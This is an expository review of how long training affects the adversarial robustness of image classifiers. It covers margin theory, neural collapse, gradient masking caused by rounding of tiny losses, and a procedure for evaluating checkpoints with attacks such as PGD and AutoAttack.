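If a linear classifier chooses the first of two classes whenever its score w·x is positive, the distance from x to the boundary is |w·x| / ‖w‖, the formula behind DeepFool. The boundary moves only if the direction of w changes. Multiplying w by 10 shrinks the loss because the scores become ten times larger, but it also multiplies ‖w‖ by 10, so the distance stays the same.

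The table shows this for two points of the first class, (2, 1) and (1, 2). The loss on each is e^(−score), which behaves much like cross-entropy once the scores are large.

| w | Total loss | Distance of (2, 1) | Distance of (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | 0.0068 | 2 | 1 |
| (50, 0) | 0.0000000000000000000002 | 2 | 1 |
| (3.54, 3.54) | 0.00005 | 2.12 | 2.12 |

Gradient descent lengthens w and turns it at the same time. Each point pulls w towards itself with a strength of e^(−score), so in the first row the point (1, 2), which is closer to the boundary, pulls 148 times as hard as the other, and the next step turns w mostly towards it. As the scores grow, so does this imbalance, until the closest points almost entirely determine the direction of w. Soudry and colleagues proved that if a linear classifier can separate the data, the direction of w approaches the one that maximises the distance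 from the boundary to the nearest training point. In this one-layer case, training past zero error does push the boundary away from the nearest training points.

### The margin in a deep network

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended part of this result to deep networks. Their main condition is that the network is homogeneous of order k, meaning that multiplying all its weights by a positive number c multiplies every score by c^k. Doubling the weights of a homogeneous three-layer network, for example, makes its scores eight times larger and leaves its answers unchanged. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains that a network of ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, qualifies only if it has no skip connections (which let a signal bypass a layer) and no bias terms (constants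 added to a unit's input) beyond the first layer.

Since scaling the weights can't change the answers, Lyu and Li divide its effect out:

normalised margin = q / ‖θ‖^k

Here q is the smallest logit gap over the training set and ‖θ‖ is the length of the vector of all the weights. The smallest gap is hard to track because different images can set it at different times, so the theorem uses a smoothed margin, log(1/J) / ‖θ‖^k, where J is the exponential loss summed over the training images. Once J is below 1, the smoothed margin never decreases, and it rises whenever the direction of the weights is changing. The normalised margin can still fall temporarily, but it differs from the smoothed margin by at most log N / ‖θ‖^k for N training images, which shrinks to zero as the weights grow.

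*Flavors of Margin* (Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues, 2024) gives a short proof for training in infinitely small steps. Here is the version for ordinary gradient descent.

1. Let g be the length of the gradient of J. The weights move at speed g and J falls at the rate g², so log(1/J) grows at a proportional rate of g² / (J log(1/J)).
2. The length ‖θ‖ can't grow faster than g, so ‖θ‖^k grows at a proportional rate of at most kg / ‖θ‖.
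3. The smoothed margin is the first quantity divided by the second. It can't fall if g‖θ‖ is at least k J log(1/J).
4. In a homogeneous network, stretching the weights changes each logit gap qₙ at k times its own size. The part of the gradient that points along θ, multiplied by ‖θ‖, therefore equals k times the sum of qₙe^(−qₙ) over the training images.
5. Every qₙ is at least log(1/J), because no single image's loss can exceed the total. The sum is then at least J log(1/J), and since g is at least as large as its part along θ, the inequality in step 3 holds.

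Zero training error alone doesn't meet the theorem's condition on the loss. For cross-entropy, Lyu and Li require the total loss over all the training images to be below ln 2, about 0.69. With 50,000 images, the average loss has to fall below 0.000014. The imagined network in the first table of training figures had an average loss of 0.0001 after 300 epochs, or a total of 5, so the theorem would not yet have applied. The network's margin might already have been growing, though.

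‖θ‖^k also grows slowly. Lyu and Li proved that it grows in proportion to log T, where T is the sum of the learning rates over all steps so far, and that the loss falls slightly faster than 1/T. At a constant learning rate, doubling ‖θ‖^k requires squaring the training time, for example from a thousand units to a million.

### How much the theorem guarantees

A margin that never falls could still settle at a low value. Lyu and Li proved that any direction the weights settle in satisfies the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions for the problem of finding the largest normalised margin. *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning* (2020) proved that the direction does settle. Any best solution must meet the KKT conditions, much as the slope must be zero at the top of a hill. But the slope is also zero at other places, so meeting the conditions doesn't show that the margin is the largest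 possible.

In *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021) found that training a fully connected network with no ReLU units reaches the largest margin, whatever the number of layers. For two-layer ReLU networks, however, they constructed a training set on which gradient descent from a random start has a positive probability of settling at a point where a small change to the weights would enlarge the margin. Convolutional networks, which use the same weights at many positions in the image, can also end up at such points.

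*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extended Lyu and Li's theorem to networks that are only nearly homogeneous, including ones with skip connections. For these networks, the loss must first fall below a stricter threshold, which depends on how far the network departs from homogeneity. After that, a close approximation to the normalised margin never falls, as in the original theorem.

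The kind of margin that grows depends on the training method, though. Tsilivis and colleagues proved that each method in a broad family increases a margin measured with its own norm. In a linear classifier, gradient descent increases the smallest L2 distance to the boundary. Sign gradient descent, which moves every weight by the same amount, increases the smallest L1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes to all the pixels. Most robustness tests use the L-infinity distance instead. Deniz and colleagues trained their LeNet with Adam, which is closely related to sign gradient descent. One analysis of homogeneous networks suggested that Adam favours the L2 margin, while a later analysis of linear models suggested that it favours the L1 margin.

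A more serious limitation is that, in a deep network, the normalised margin isn't a distance between images. *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) distinguishes the logit margin, a difference between two of the network's outputs, from the distance an image must move to reach the boundary. Relating the two requires a Lipschitz constant β, the kind of limit on slope that CLEVER estimates. If β is calculated after dividing out the scale of the weights, the distance to the boundary is at least the normalised margin divided by β. If training doubles the margin but triples β, the guaranteed distance shrinks by a third.

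The guarantee also depends on the single training image with the smallest logit gap. The other images can move closer to the boundary while that one moves away, and the theorem doesn't cover test images. Other proofs show that some networks with large margins remain easy to fool. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether longer training makes a classifier more robust.

### Ten thousand epochs on MNIST

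Lyu and Li trained a convolutional network with four layers of weights on MNIST, once with bias terms in every layer and once with them only in the first. At a constant learning rate of 0.01, both versions fitted the training set after about 100 epochs. The normalised margin kept rising after that, but slowly, because the gradient shrinks along with the loss. It had reached only about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs.

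To speed this up, they raised the learning rate as the loss fell, setting it to a base value divided by the previous epoch's average loss. If an epoch lowered the loss, they increased the base value; otherwise, they reduced it and repeated the epoch. The network fitted the training set after about 20 epochs, and the margin reached about 0.0012 after 10,000, nearly seven times the margin reached with a constant learning rate. The loss fell below 10^(−800), too small for a computer's usual number format, so they rewrote the calculation to track the loss relative to its previous value.

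They then measured L2 robustness at five checkpoints of the version with bias terms only in the first layer.

| Epochs | Average training loss | Normalised margin | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 10^(−10) | 0.000057 | 99.3% |
| 75 | 10^(−15) | 0.000095 | 99.3% |
| 107 | 10^(−20) | 0.00013 | 99.3% |
| 935 | 10^(−120) | 0.00046 | 99.2% |
| 10,000 | 10^(−882) | 0.0012 | 99.1% |

Lyu and Li ran the Carlini-Wagner attack directly on each checkpoint, which avoids the problem with the transferred examples used by Deniz, Pedraza and their colleagues. They counted misclassified test images as having zero robustness, so a loss of clean accuracy could not be mistaken for a gain in robustness.

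On the training images, robust accuracy at L2 radii below about 0.3 rose with each checkpoint. At larger radii it rose over the first four checkpoints, but at some of these radii the last was little or no better than the second, third and fourth. On the test images, robust accuracy barely differed between checkpoints below a radius of about 0.2. Above that, it rose from the first checkpoint to the fourth, and the last was clearly better than the first. All these gains came after training error had reached zero.

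Robustness improved much less than the margin grew. Between epochs 935 and 10,000, the margin grew about two and a half times, while robustness barely improved at some radii. Lyu and Li suggest that the Lipschitz constant near the images may also have changed, and propose combining longer training with methods that keep this constant low.

The size of the logits may also distort the measurement. An average loss of 10^(−10) corresponds to logit gaps of roughly 20 on the hardest images, and a loss of 10^(−882) to gaps of roughly 2,000. A tiny loss can stall attacks that follow the loss gradient, but it doesn't stall the Carlini-Wagner attack, which works on logits. However, that attack has to balance the logit gap against the size of the perturbation, and settings that suit gaps of 20 may produce needlessly large perturbations at gaps of 2,000. The later checkpoints would then look more robust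 than they are. When Lyu and Li repeated the test with different learning rates and numbers of search steps, the order of the curves stayed the same, so this problem is less likely to explain the whole gain.

Test accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points, about 20 images out of 10,000. Deniz and colleagues described the same pattern of more robustness with slightly less accuracy, although the loss here is tiny. However, MNIST is an unusually easy dataset, and few people train for 10,000 epochs on a schedule like this. Lyu and Li also trained a larger network, a version of VGG, on CIFAR-10. Its normalised margin rose too, but they measured robustness only on MNIST.

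### Networks whose boundaries moved closer

Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, found instead that the boundary moved closer to the images as training continued. They trained small networks and used DeepFool after every epoch to estimate the distance to the boundary for 1,000 randomly chosen training and test images. On Fashion-MNIST the average distance jumped after the first epoch and then declined, steeply at first and more slowly later. Training and test images were about equally far from the boundary throughout. The published curves cover 40 epochs, and the paper reports that the trend continued with longer training.

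Mickisch and colleagues considered overfitting as a cause but pointed out that the distance between the images and the boundary shrank while test error was still improving. Their explanation is that the loss penalizes mistakes, so training moves the boundary towards misclassified images until it passes them, which leaves newly corrected images very close to it. The boundary also got closer to correctly classified images as a group, and they did not think that newly corrected images could account for all of this change.

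This mechanism should stop once no training images are misclassified. The Fashion-MNIST network had not reached that point by epoch 40, so most of its decline may have happened in an earlier phase of training than the one Lyu and Li studied. The MNIST result is harder to reconcile with theirs, because a fully connected network's average distance kept shrinking slightly even after its training error fell almost to zero within a few epochs. The remaining errors may have been enough to attract the boundary, and the loss was probably far above 10^(−10), where Lyu and Li's comparison begins. The two groups also measured different quantities, and an average distance can fall while the smallest margin rises.

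On CIFAR-10, *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) reports a third pattern for a ResNet-50, a 50-layer network with skip connections. The average distance from test images to the boundary fell rapidly in the first few epochs, then fluctuated for many more without falling further. This result and the rise and fall in the number of vulnerable training images that Arpit and colleagues saw make it plausible that standard training first brings the boundary closer to the images and moves it away only later, if at all.

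### Neural collapse

The broadest measurements of the zero-error phase are in Papyan, Han and Donoho's *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. They trained VGG, ResNet and DenseNet networks on each of seven datasets, from MNIST to ImageNet, for 300 or 350 epochs. They studied each image's features, the numbers that the network's final layer turns into class scores.

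During the zero-error phase, the features settled into a simple arrangement called neural collapse. The features of all the training images in a class moved towards the class average. Measured from the overall average, the class averages became equal in length and spread out at the widest equal angles possible, about 96 degrees for ten classes. The final layer's weights for each class lined up with that class's average, so the network came to choose the class whose average was nearest to the image's features.

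This arrangement puts the boundaries as far as possible from the class averages in feature space, and random or adversarial noise added to the features would have to be large to change the predicted class. But an attacker changes pixels, and the earlier layers may turn a tiny change in the pixels into a large change in the features. Like the normalised margin, the geometry near the output therefore doesn't determine how far the image is from the boundary.

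Papyan and colleagues ran DeepFool on 100 test images for each of the 21 combinations of network and dataset. They measured robustness as the L2 size of the perturbation that changes the network's answer, divided by the L2 size of the image and averaged over the 100 images. From the first epoch with zero training error to the last epoch, this measure rose by a median of 0.0252 and a mean of 0.2452 across the 21 combinations. They also report that most of the improvement in robustness during training came after training error reached zero.

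The large gap between the median and the mean shows that the gains were very uneven. At least 11 of the 21 combinations gained no more than 0.0252, so the other ten must have gained about 0.49 on average to bring the mean to 0.2452. Their perturbations therefore grew by about half the size of the image. A few combinations may have gained even more and the rest very little. Gains this large are surprising for standard training, and they could partly reflect DeepFool overshooting or struggling on very confident networks. The median is a better guide to the typical gain. It isn't trivial, since DeepFool's perturbations on a small CIFAR-10 network averaged only 3% of the image's size in the original experiments.

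Test accuracy also rose in 18 of the 21 combinations, with a median gain of 0.35 percentage points, so robustness usually improved without a loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, for example, the VGG network's accuracy rose from 87.85% to 88.65%. The exceptions were DenseNet on CIFAR-100 and both ResNet and DenseNet on ImageNet. The largest drop was for DenseNet on ImageNet, from 65.04% to 62.38%. These experiments support a late gain in robustness, but they give little reason to attribute the gain to overfitting.

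Papyan and colleagues selected and trained their networks in ways that weaken the evidence somewhat. They tried 25 learning rates for each combination (10 on ImageNet) and kept the network with the lowest test error in the last epoch, which favours runs that improved late. They also cut the learning rate to a tenth of its value twice during each run. If a cut came after training error had reached zero, some of the later improvement may have come from the cut rather than from continued training.

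Their training also differed from the margin theorem's setting by using weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Weight decay limits how far a network can reduce its loss by scaling up its weights, so more of the reduction has to come from changing their direction. Lyu and Li cite an earlier proof that, in homogeneous networks, the best weights under such a penalty approach the largest-margin direction as the penalty shrinks to zero. That could help explain why robustness rose within 350 epochs here, whereas Lyu and Li needed an extreme learning-rate schedule to enlarge the margin quickly.

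The choice of loss may matter too. *On the Optimization Landscape of Neural Collapse under MSE Loss* (2022) cites a follow-up experiment in which networks trained with squared error collapsed in fewer epochs and were more robust than networks trained with cross-entropy. Some networks do not collapse within a realistic training time. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) tracked networks on two image and two text datasets for more than three times the usual number of steps, and the features within each class never fully converged.

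### Attacks on collapsed networks

A network can remain defenceless at the usual attack radius even if the decision boundary moves further from the images. If the typical L2 distance to the boundary doubled from 0.3 to 0.6, an attacker allowed to change every pixel value by up to 8/255 would probably succeed both before and after, because those changes can move a CIFAR-10 image by an L2 distance of up to 1.7.

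Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, tested collapsed networks at that radius. They trained a VGG and an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 400 epochs, well past the point where training error reached zero, and attacked them with ten steps of PGD. Accuracy fell to essentially 0%, whereas random noise of a similar size hardly disturbed the arrangement of the features.

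Su and colleagues also found that the attacks moved images' features from the average of the correct class to near the average of another class, rather than scattering them. When the researchers chose the wrong class in advance, the attack succeeded every time, and the features again landed in nearly the same direction as that class's average. The wide spacing between classes therefore gave no protection against these attacks.

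Collapse isn't necessary for robustness either. Networks that Su and colleagues trained on adversarial images did collapse, and their features kept the arrangement under attack. But TRADES, another training method that uses perturbed images, produced robust networks with roughly ten times as much variation within each class and no clear sign of the arrangement.

A later comparison is more direct, although it was designed to test a defence. In *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 for 300 epochs so that its features collapsed over several of its last layers. It reached 92.03% clean accuracy and 4.91% accuracy under AutoPGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD in AutoAttack, at a radius of 8/255. A standard ResNet-18 without marked clustering reached 92.24% and 4.9%. The two networks differ in design,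 so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of collapse, but any benefit was too small to show at this radius.

Both groups found that early or middle layers classified attacked images more accurately than the last layer. Su and colleagues assigned attacked images to the nearest class average in an early layer and classified about 40% of them correctly. Sun and colleagues combined three such layers with a detector for adversarial images and reached 44.17%, with 82.77% accuracy on clean images. Both groups computed the attacks on the full network, whose output comes from the last layer. An attack aimed directly at these earlier layers could probably reduce accuracy much further, so these figures do not show that standard training produced a robust classifier inside the network.

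## Can a long-trained classifier look robust only because attacks on it fail?

When an attack fails on an image, an adversarial example may still exist within the radius. Long training makes attacks more likely to miss such examples because it enlarges the weights, and therefore the logits, until the gradient of the loss becomes too small to compute accurately. This is a form of gradient masking, and it can occur in a network that was not designed as a defence.

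### How a tiny loss disables the attack

Take a classifier with two classes, and let g be the logit gap on a correctly classified image x. The probability on the correct class is p = 1/(1 + e^(−g)), and the cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^(−g)). The gradient of the loss with respect to the image is then

∇L = −(1 − p) · ∇g, where 1 − p = 1/(1 + e^g).

The factor 1 − p is the probability that the network gives to the wrong class. The direction of the attack comes entirely from ∇g, which shows how each pixel affects the gap. The minus sign is there because the loss rises as the gap shrinks.

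At a gap of 2 the probability of error is 0.119, and at a gap of 20 it is about 0.000000002. With exact arithmetic, the smaller factor would not hinder FGSM or the L-infinity version of PGD, because both use only the sign of each gradient entry, which multiplying by a positive number does not change.

To compute p, however, a program adds e^(−g) to 1. In the usual 32-bit format, this sum rounds to exactly 1 once e^(−g) falls below 2^(−24), which happens when the gap g exceeds 24 × ln 2, or about 16.6. The program then computes p as 1 and the probability of error as 0.

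| Logit gap | True probability of error | 1 − p in 32-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.119 |
| 10 | 0.0000454 | 0.0000454 |
| 15 | 0.000000306 | 0.000000358 |
| 17 | 0.000000041 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.000000002 | 0 |

*A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (2026) gives the same threshold of 16.6 for 32-bit numbers and a threshold of about 5.5 for bf16, a 16-bit format. The paper is about training, which needs gradients just as attacks do. Small networks learning modular addition stalled on reaching the threshold in bf16, and in 32-bit arithmetic their loss spiked repeatedly there. *Grokking or Glitching?* (2026) adds that the computed loss also becomes exactly zero at the threshold.

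The gradient vanishes one part at a time. A program usually computes it as the sum of (p − 1) times the gradient of the correct class's score and (1 − p) times the gradient of the wrong class's score. It takes the factor 1 − p directly from the softmax instead of subtracting p from 1. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) explains that rounding removes the correct class's part while the wrong class's part can remain, because the number format can store a very small number but rounds the sum of 1 and that number to 1.

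The gradient left after rounding can have the wrong sign. Suppose that brightening a pixel raises the correct class's score at a rate of 3 and the wrong class's score at a rate of 1. The gap between the scores then grows at a rate of 2, so an attacker should darken the pixel. If rounding removes the correct class's term from the gradient, only the wrong class's term remains, and FGSM brightens the pixel instead.

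At much larger gaps, the second part also disappears. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, analyzed an image with logits of 49.2 and −48.6. The wrong class's probability was so small that the 32-bit calculation returned zero, making the whole gradient zero. FGSM then leaves the image unchanged, and the experimenter records it as robust.

### Shrinking the logits to restore the gradient

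Dividing all the logits by the same positive number changes the loss but none of the network's answers, so it can't change the network's true robustness. Dividing by 10 reduces a gap of 20 to 2, and the probability of error becomes 0.119 again.

Croce and Hein tested a published CIFAR-10 defence with 81.30% clean accuracy. Almost every entry of the loss gradient was zero, and their cross-entropy attack left an apparent robust accuracy of 79.67%. Dividing the logits by a constant made PGD far more effective, and the full set of AutoAttack attacks lowered robust accuracy to 40.22%.

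Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, calculated how far to shrink the logits. Before every step, their attack picks the scale that makes the gradient largest relative to the rounding error. With two classes, their formula gives a gap of about 1.28 between the scaled logits. On the same defence, accuracy after 100 steps of PGD was 79.12% with ordinary cross-entropy and 40.12% with the rescaled version.

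*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes enlarging a trained model's logits at test time. This makes the model extremely overconfident and disrupts an attacker's search without moving the decision boundary. Long training can both enlarge the logits and move the boundary, so an experimenter has to separate the two effects.

### A direct test on ordinary networks

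Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, examined whether conventionally trained classifiers can look robust only because attacks on them fail. They trained three networks on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, without weight decay or other explicit regularisation: a small one with four convolutional layers, the same one with batch normalisation (which rescales the values inside a network to keep them in a steady range), and a 28-layer wide ResNet. The attacks had an L-infinity radius of 4/255, half the usual radius.

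They first ran each attack in its standard form, which raises the loss for the correct label. On the images where it failed, they ran it again, this time lowering the loss computed with the runner-up class as the label. With two classes, this loss is log(1 + e^g), where g is the correct class's logit minus the runner-up's, and its gradient is p · ∇g, where p is the predicted probability of the correct class. When g is 20, p is almost exactly 1, so the attack gets nearly the full gradient of g.

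| Network | Clean accuracy | FGSM, standard | FGSM, new target added | PGD, standard | PGD, new target added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 84.75% | 19.50% | 10.79% | 2.55% | 1.68% |
| Small, batch-normalised | 87.09% | 28.66% | 9.93% | 6.26% | 0.10% |
| Wide ResNet | 91.65% | 21.90% | 11.34% | 0.02% | 0% |

On the wide ResNet, about half of the apparent robustness to FGSM disappeared. The PGD result for the batch-normalised network is more striking, because many researchers rely on PGD as a strong test. Under PGD, about one image in 16 appeared safe, but at most one in 1,000 actually was.

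The PGD comparison is also fairer than the FGSM one. Lee and Chandrakasan gave standard PGD as many random starts as the improved version had attempts in total. FGSM has no random start, so its improved version had an extra attempt, which may account for some of the drop.

Other measurements point to the logit gap as the cause. On a version of the small network, the average gap was 7.20 for images that FGSM fooled at a radius of 8/255. For images it didn't fool, the average gap was 18.73, just above the rounding threshold of 16.6, and the average gradient was about 60 times smaller. A transferred attack also worked slightly better than the direct one. The network's accuracy was 13.22% on FGSM images made with a separately trained copy of it and 14.04% on images made with the network itself. A direct attack should normally do much better than a transferred one.

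Weight decay reduced the problem, as it should if large weights are responsible. On the small network, adding the new target lowered FGSM accuracy by 8.71 percentage points without weight decay and by 4.48 points with it. For PGD, the drops were 0.87 and 0.19 points. Using four times as many units in each layer increased the drops without weight decay to 19.48 points for FGSM and 4.51 for PGD.

Masking can therefore distort comparisons between networks. In another test, with an L2 radius of 1, a network 16 times as wide as the narrowest one appeared 10.14 points more robust under PGD. The advantage shrank to 0.41 points after Lee and Chandrakasan corrected for the tiny loss and for a lesser problem with ReLU and pooling units. These units can switch on or off as the image changes, which can make the gradient inaccurate.

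### Attacks that stop too early

An attack can also fail because it runs for too few steps. Lee and Chandrakasan trained another wide ResNet with weight decay that grew stronger as training went on. Against a five-step PGD attack with an L2 radius of 0.5, it kept 7.11% accuracy, compared with 0.12% for a network trained without regularisation. When the attack ran for 100 steps, the regularised network's accuracy fell below 0.1%.

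The attack already included the corrections for tiny losses, so rounding wasn't the cause. The network's loss was harder to approximate with a straight line, so each gradient was useful over a shorter distance. Using two of the five gradient calculations to find a better starting point also helped the attack, reducing accuracy to 3.60% with the same amount of computation.

This matters for long training because a late checkpoint may differ from an early one in where its decision boundary lies and in how quickly an attack works on it. Lee and Chandrakasan tested their networks only at the end of training, so their results don't show how either kind of failure develops from epoch to epoch.

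### Twenty epochs and a hundred

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) comes closer to that question by comparing two 18-layer ResNets given standard training on CIFAR-10, one for 20 epochs and one for 100. Both classified all the sampled training images correctly. The attacks below used a radius of 8/255 on test images.

| | 20 epochs | 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 81.5% | 97.5% |
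| FGSM | 3.0% | 43.0% |
| PGD, 25 steps | 0% | 0% |
| AutoAttack | 0% | 0% |
| SPSA | 12.0% | 0% |

PGD and AutoAttack show that neither network had any robustness at this radius, but someone who used only FGSM would conclude that longer training had made the network far more robust. SPSA, which estimates the gradient by querying the network with many slightly altered images, even worked better against the longer-trained network.

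The two networks may not be checkpoints from a single run, and the gap in their clean accuracy is large enough to suggest other differences in training. The percentages also move in steps of half a point or more, which suggests a sample of only about 200 images. Neither problem could plausibly explain a 40-point rise under FGSM alongside 0% under PGD.

Rounding probably wasn't the main cause here, because PGD succeeded using gradients from the same network. A better explanation is that the first gradient pointed in a poor direction, which PGD could correct in later steps. Gomes compared the FGSM and PGD perturbations using cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It was 0.29 for the network trained for 20 epochs and 0.06 for the one trained for 100, compared with 0.72 for a network adversarially trained with PGD at 8/255.

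This similarity was one of five measures of masking that Gomes compared across more than 20 networks, most of them defences. It and a related similarity between successive PGD perturbations were the best two. Both tracked how much accuracy fell when he replaced FGSM with a stronger attack. They take little compute, but their normal values depend on the type of network, and a low value doesn't prove that a network lacks robustness. They are most useful as a warning that a result from a weak attack may be wrong.

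### Failure at the largest possible radius

Mahmood and colleagues found an extreme case in classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. They trained six models on 40-by-50-pixel greyscale images, without any defence against attacks. The task was easy, and most models became extremely confident. When the researchers began a PGD attack on a 20-layer ResNet trained only on clearly filled or empty bubbles, the first gradient was zero on all 1,000 images they tried.

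The researchers then ran AutoPGD at radii up to 255/255. At that radius an attacker can replace any image with any other, so a classifier that predicts each of the two classes for some images can't be robust. The ResNet still kept 100% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack. When they attacked the logit gap instead, accuracy fell to 0%.

The same ResNet had some real resistance at smaller radii. Even the stronger attack left 99.5% accuracy at 16/255 and 92.1% at 32/255, probably because filled and empty bubbles look so different. Masking and robustness can therefore occur in the same network.

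When the ResNet was trained on a harder set that included ambiguous marks, its accuracy under the cross-entropy attack instead rose from 16.8% at a radius of 4/255 to 64.7% at 16/255. Real robust accuracy can't rise with the radius, because a larger radius includes every perturbation that a smaller one allows. The attack on the logit gap reduced accuracy to 0% at every radius tested. Under the cross-entropy attack, the accuracy of a VGG network trained on the same images went from 0% at 64/255 back up to 45.3% at 255/255.

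Mahmood and colleagues believed they were the first to see this kind of masking in classifiers without defences, but Lee and Chandrakasan had reported it five years earlier. The ballot study shows that this masking can become severe when a task is easy enough for the network to reach near-total confidence.

### Which earlier results this puts in doubt

Masking has little effect on the transferred examples in the two Spanish papers, because the researchers made them at the validation peak, when the loss was still well above zero. It could affect the empirical robustness score of Pedraza and colleagues more, because that score depends on FGSM. A modest amount of masking could explain the score's slight rise in the overfitting regime even if the decision boundary did not move.

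The gains measured in the zero-error phase by Lyu and Li and by Papyan and colleagues are harder to dismiss, because the Carlini-Wagner attack and DeepFool both work from the logits. But a strongly curved boundary could mislead either attack, and neither group checked its results with a gradient-free attack.

### A procedure for comparing checkpoints

To test whether training past the validation peak improves robustness, an experimenter needs to compare a checkpoint from the peak with later ones from the same run. The following steps would guard against the failures above.

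1. Choose the checkpoints using a separate validation set, and keep the test set for the final measurements. Lee and Chandrakasan held out 10% of the training images for validation. Picking the peak by test accuracy would exaggerate the later decline. On 10,000 images, the best of 35 equally good checkpoints with 75% accuracy could look almost a percentage point too good if their errors were independent.

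2. Run a fresh white-box attack on every checkpoint and report robust accuracy over the whole test set. This shows whether each checkpoint has adversarial examples of its own. It is still worth testing transferred images too, because if they fool a checkpoint more often than the direct attack does, the direct attack is failing.

3. Use a loss that ignores the scale of the logits. Croce and Hein's version divides the logit gap by the difference between the highest and third-highest logits, so multiplying every logit by 10 has no effect. If a late checkpoint looks robust under cross-entropy but not under this loss, its advantage came from large logits. Across 49 models, the attack with this loss was never more than 12 percentage points worse than the best attack in AutoAttack, whereas the cross-entropy attack was up to 89 points worse. With only two classes there is no third logit, and the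 plain gap has to serve instead.

4. Increase the number of steps and random restarts until accuracy stops falling. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a set of guidelines, recommends doubling the steps and checking that the attack doesn't improve. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, white-box attacks generally need fewer than 100 or 1,000 steps. A late checkpoint that loses its lead as the steps increase was only slower to attack. Restarts show whether the result depended on an unlucky starting point, though they may not help if the gradient is zero throughout the surrounding region.

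5. Add an attack that doesn't follow the gradient, such as Square Attack. Any image that it fools and the white-box attack doesn't is evidence that the gradients are misleading. Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019), in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, built another such attack for ReLU networks, and it found similar or significantly lower robust accuracy than PGD and Carlini-Wagner. The attack should receive logits, because a probability that has rounded to 1 stays the same when the image changes slightly.

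6. Repeat the attack at a very large radius. At an L-infinity radius of 1, robust accuracy should be zero, and anything higher means that the attack is broken. This check catches only severe failures. The ResNet that Gomes trained for 100 epochs passed it under PGD, despite its misleading 43% under FGSM.

7. Measure robust accuracy at several smaller radii too. Standard networks usually score close to zero at 8/255, so a real difference between two checkpoints might appear only at 1/255 or 2/255. If the boundary has moved away from most images, the later checkpoint should do better over a range of radii. If accuracy rises as the radius grows, the attack needs fixing before anyone compares the checkpoints.

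Passing these checks makes masking unlikely but doesn't exclude it. In *Guidance Through Surrogate*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022) produced masking that was hard to detect. They trained networks on FGSM images with large random shifts and softened labels, which assign some probability to the wrong classes. One such CIFAR-10 network kept 72.9% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD, but its accuracy fell to 29.7% in 50 steps when they used a second network without masking to guide the attack. This kind of attack would be a useful extra test for any late checkpoint that still looks much more robust than the one at the validation peak.

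## Does robustness appear long after accuracy has levelled off?

*Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2024) goes much further than the measurements by Lyu, Papyan and their colleagues. It describes image classifiers that began to resist attacks long after their test accuracy had stopped improving, without any adversarial training, and calls this delayed robustness. In 2026 a second group retested the effect with AutoAttack and also found a late rise, but at a radius about one twelfth of the usual 8/255. The effect looks real for tiny perturbations, but the evidence at the usual radius is much weaker.

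The "grok" in the title comes from grokking, an older name for delayed generalisation. A network that groks fits its training data early, does badly on new data for a long time, and then improves sharply. Researchers first saw this in small transformers learning modular arithmetic. Most image classifiers don't behave this way on their test sets, so Humayun and colleagues looked for the same late improvement on adversarial images, which are harder to classify.

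### A ResNet that began to resist PGD

Their main example is a narrow 18-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 using Adam, with no weight decay or batch normalisation. Throughout training, they ran new PGD attacks on the test images, using the network's current weights. This avoids the main flaw in the experiments by Deniz, Pedraza and their colleagues, who tested most checkpoints on adversarial images made for a different checkpoint.

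Accuracy under attack began to rise after about 10,000 steps, where a step is one update of the weights, and nearly matched accuracy on clean images after about 200,000 steps. These correspond to about 13 and 256 epochs with a batch size of 64 images, or about 100 and 2,000 epochs with a batch size of 512.

The attacks used L-infinity radii of 0.03, 0.06, 0.10, 0.13, 0.16 and 0.20. The smallest is just under 8/255, and the largest is more than six times that. Each attack on CIFAR-10 took ten steps of 0.0156, so an attack that started from the original image could change a pixel value by at most 0.156, which is less than the two largest radii allow.

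Humayun and colleagues plot clean and robust accuracy but don't give the values in the text or say at which perturbation radius the two became almost equal. A small gap between them would mean less if clean accuracy were low.

Robustness also rose late in other networks, including small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a ResNet on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. A fully connected network trained on only 1,000 MNIST digits began to resist attacks after about 10,000 training steps (2,000 epochs). The MNIST attacks were stronger, with 100 steps each.

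Clean accuracy in these runs had levelled off but not fallen when robustness began to rise. Delayed robustness therefore differs from the trade-off between accuracy and robustness that Deniz and colleagues proposed, and it does not depend on training past a validation peak.

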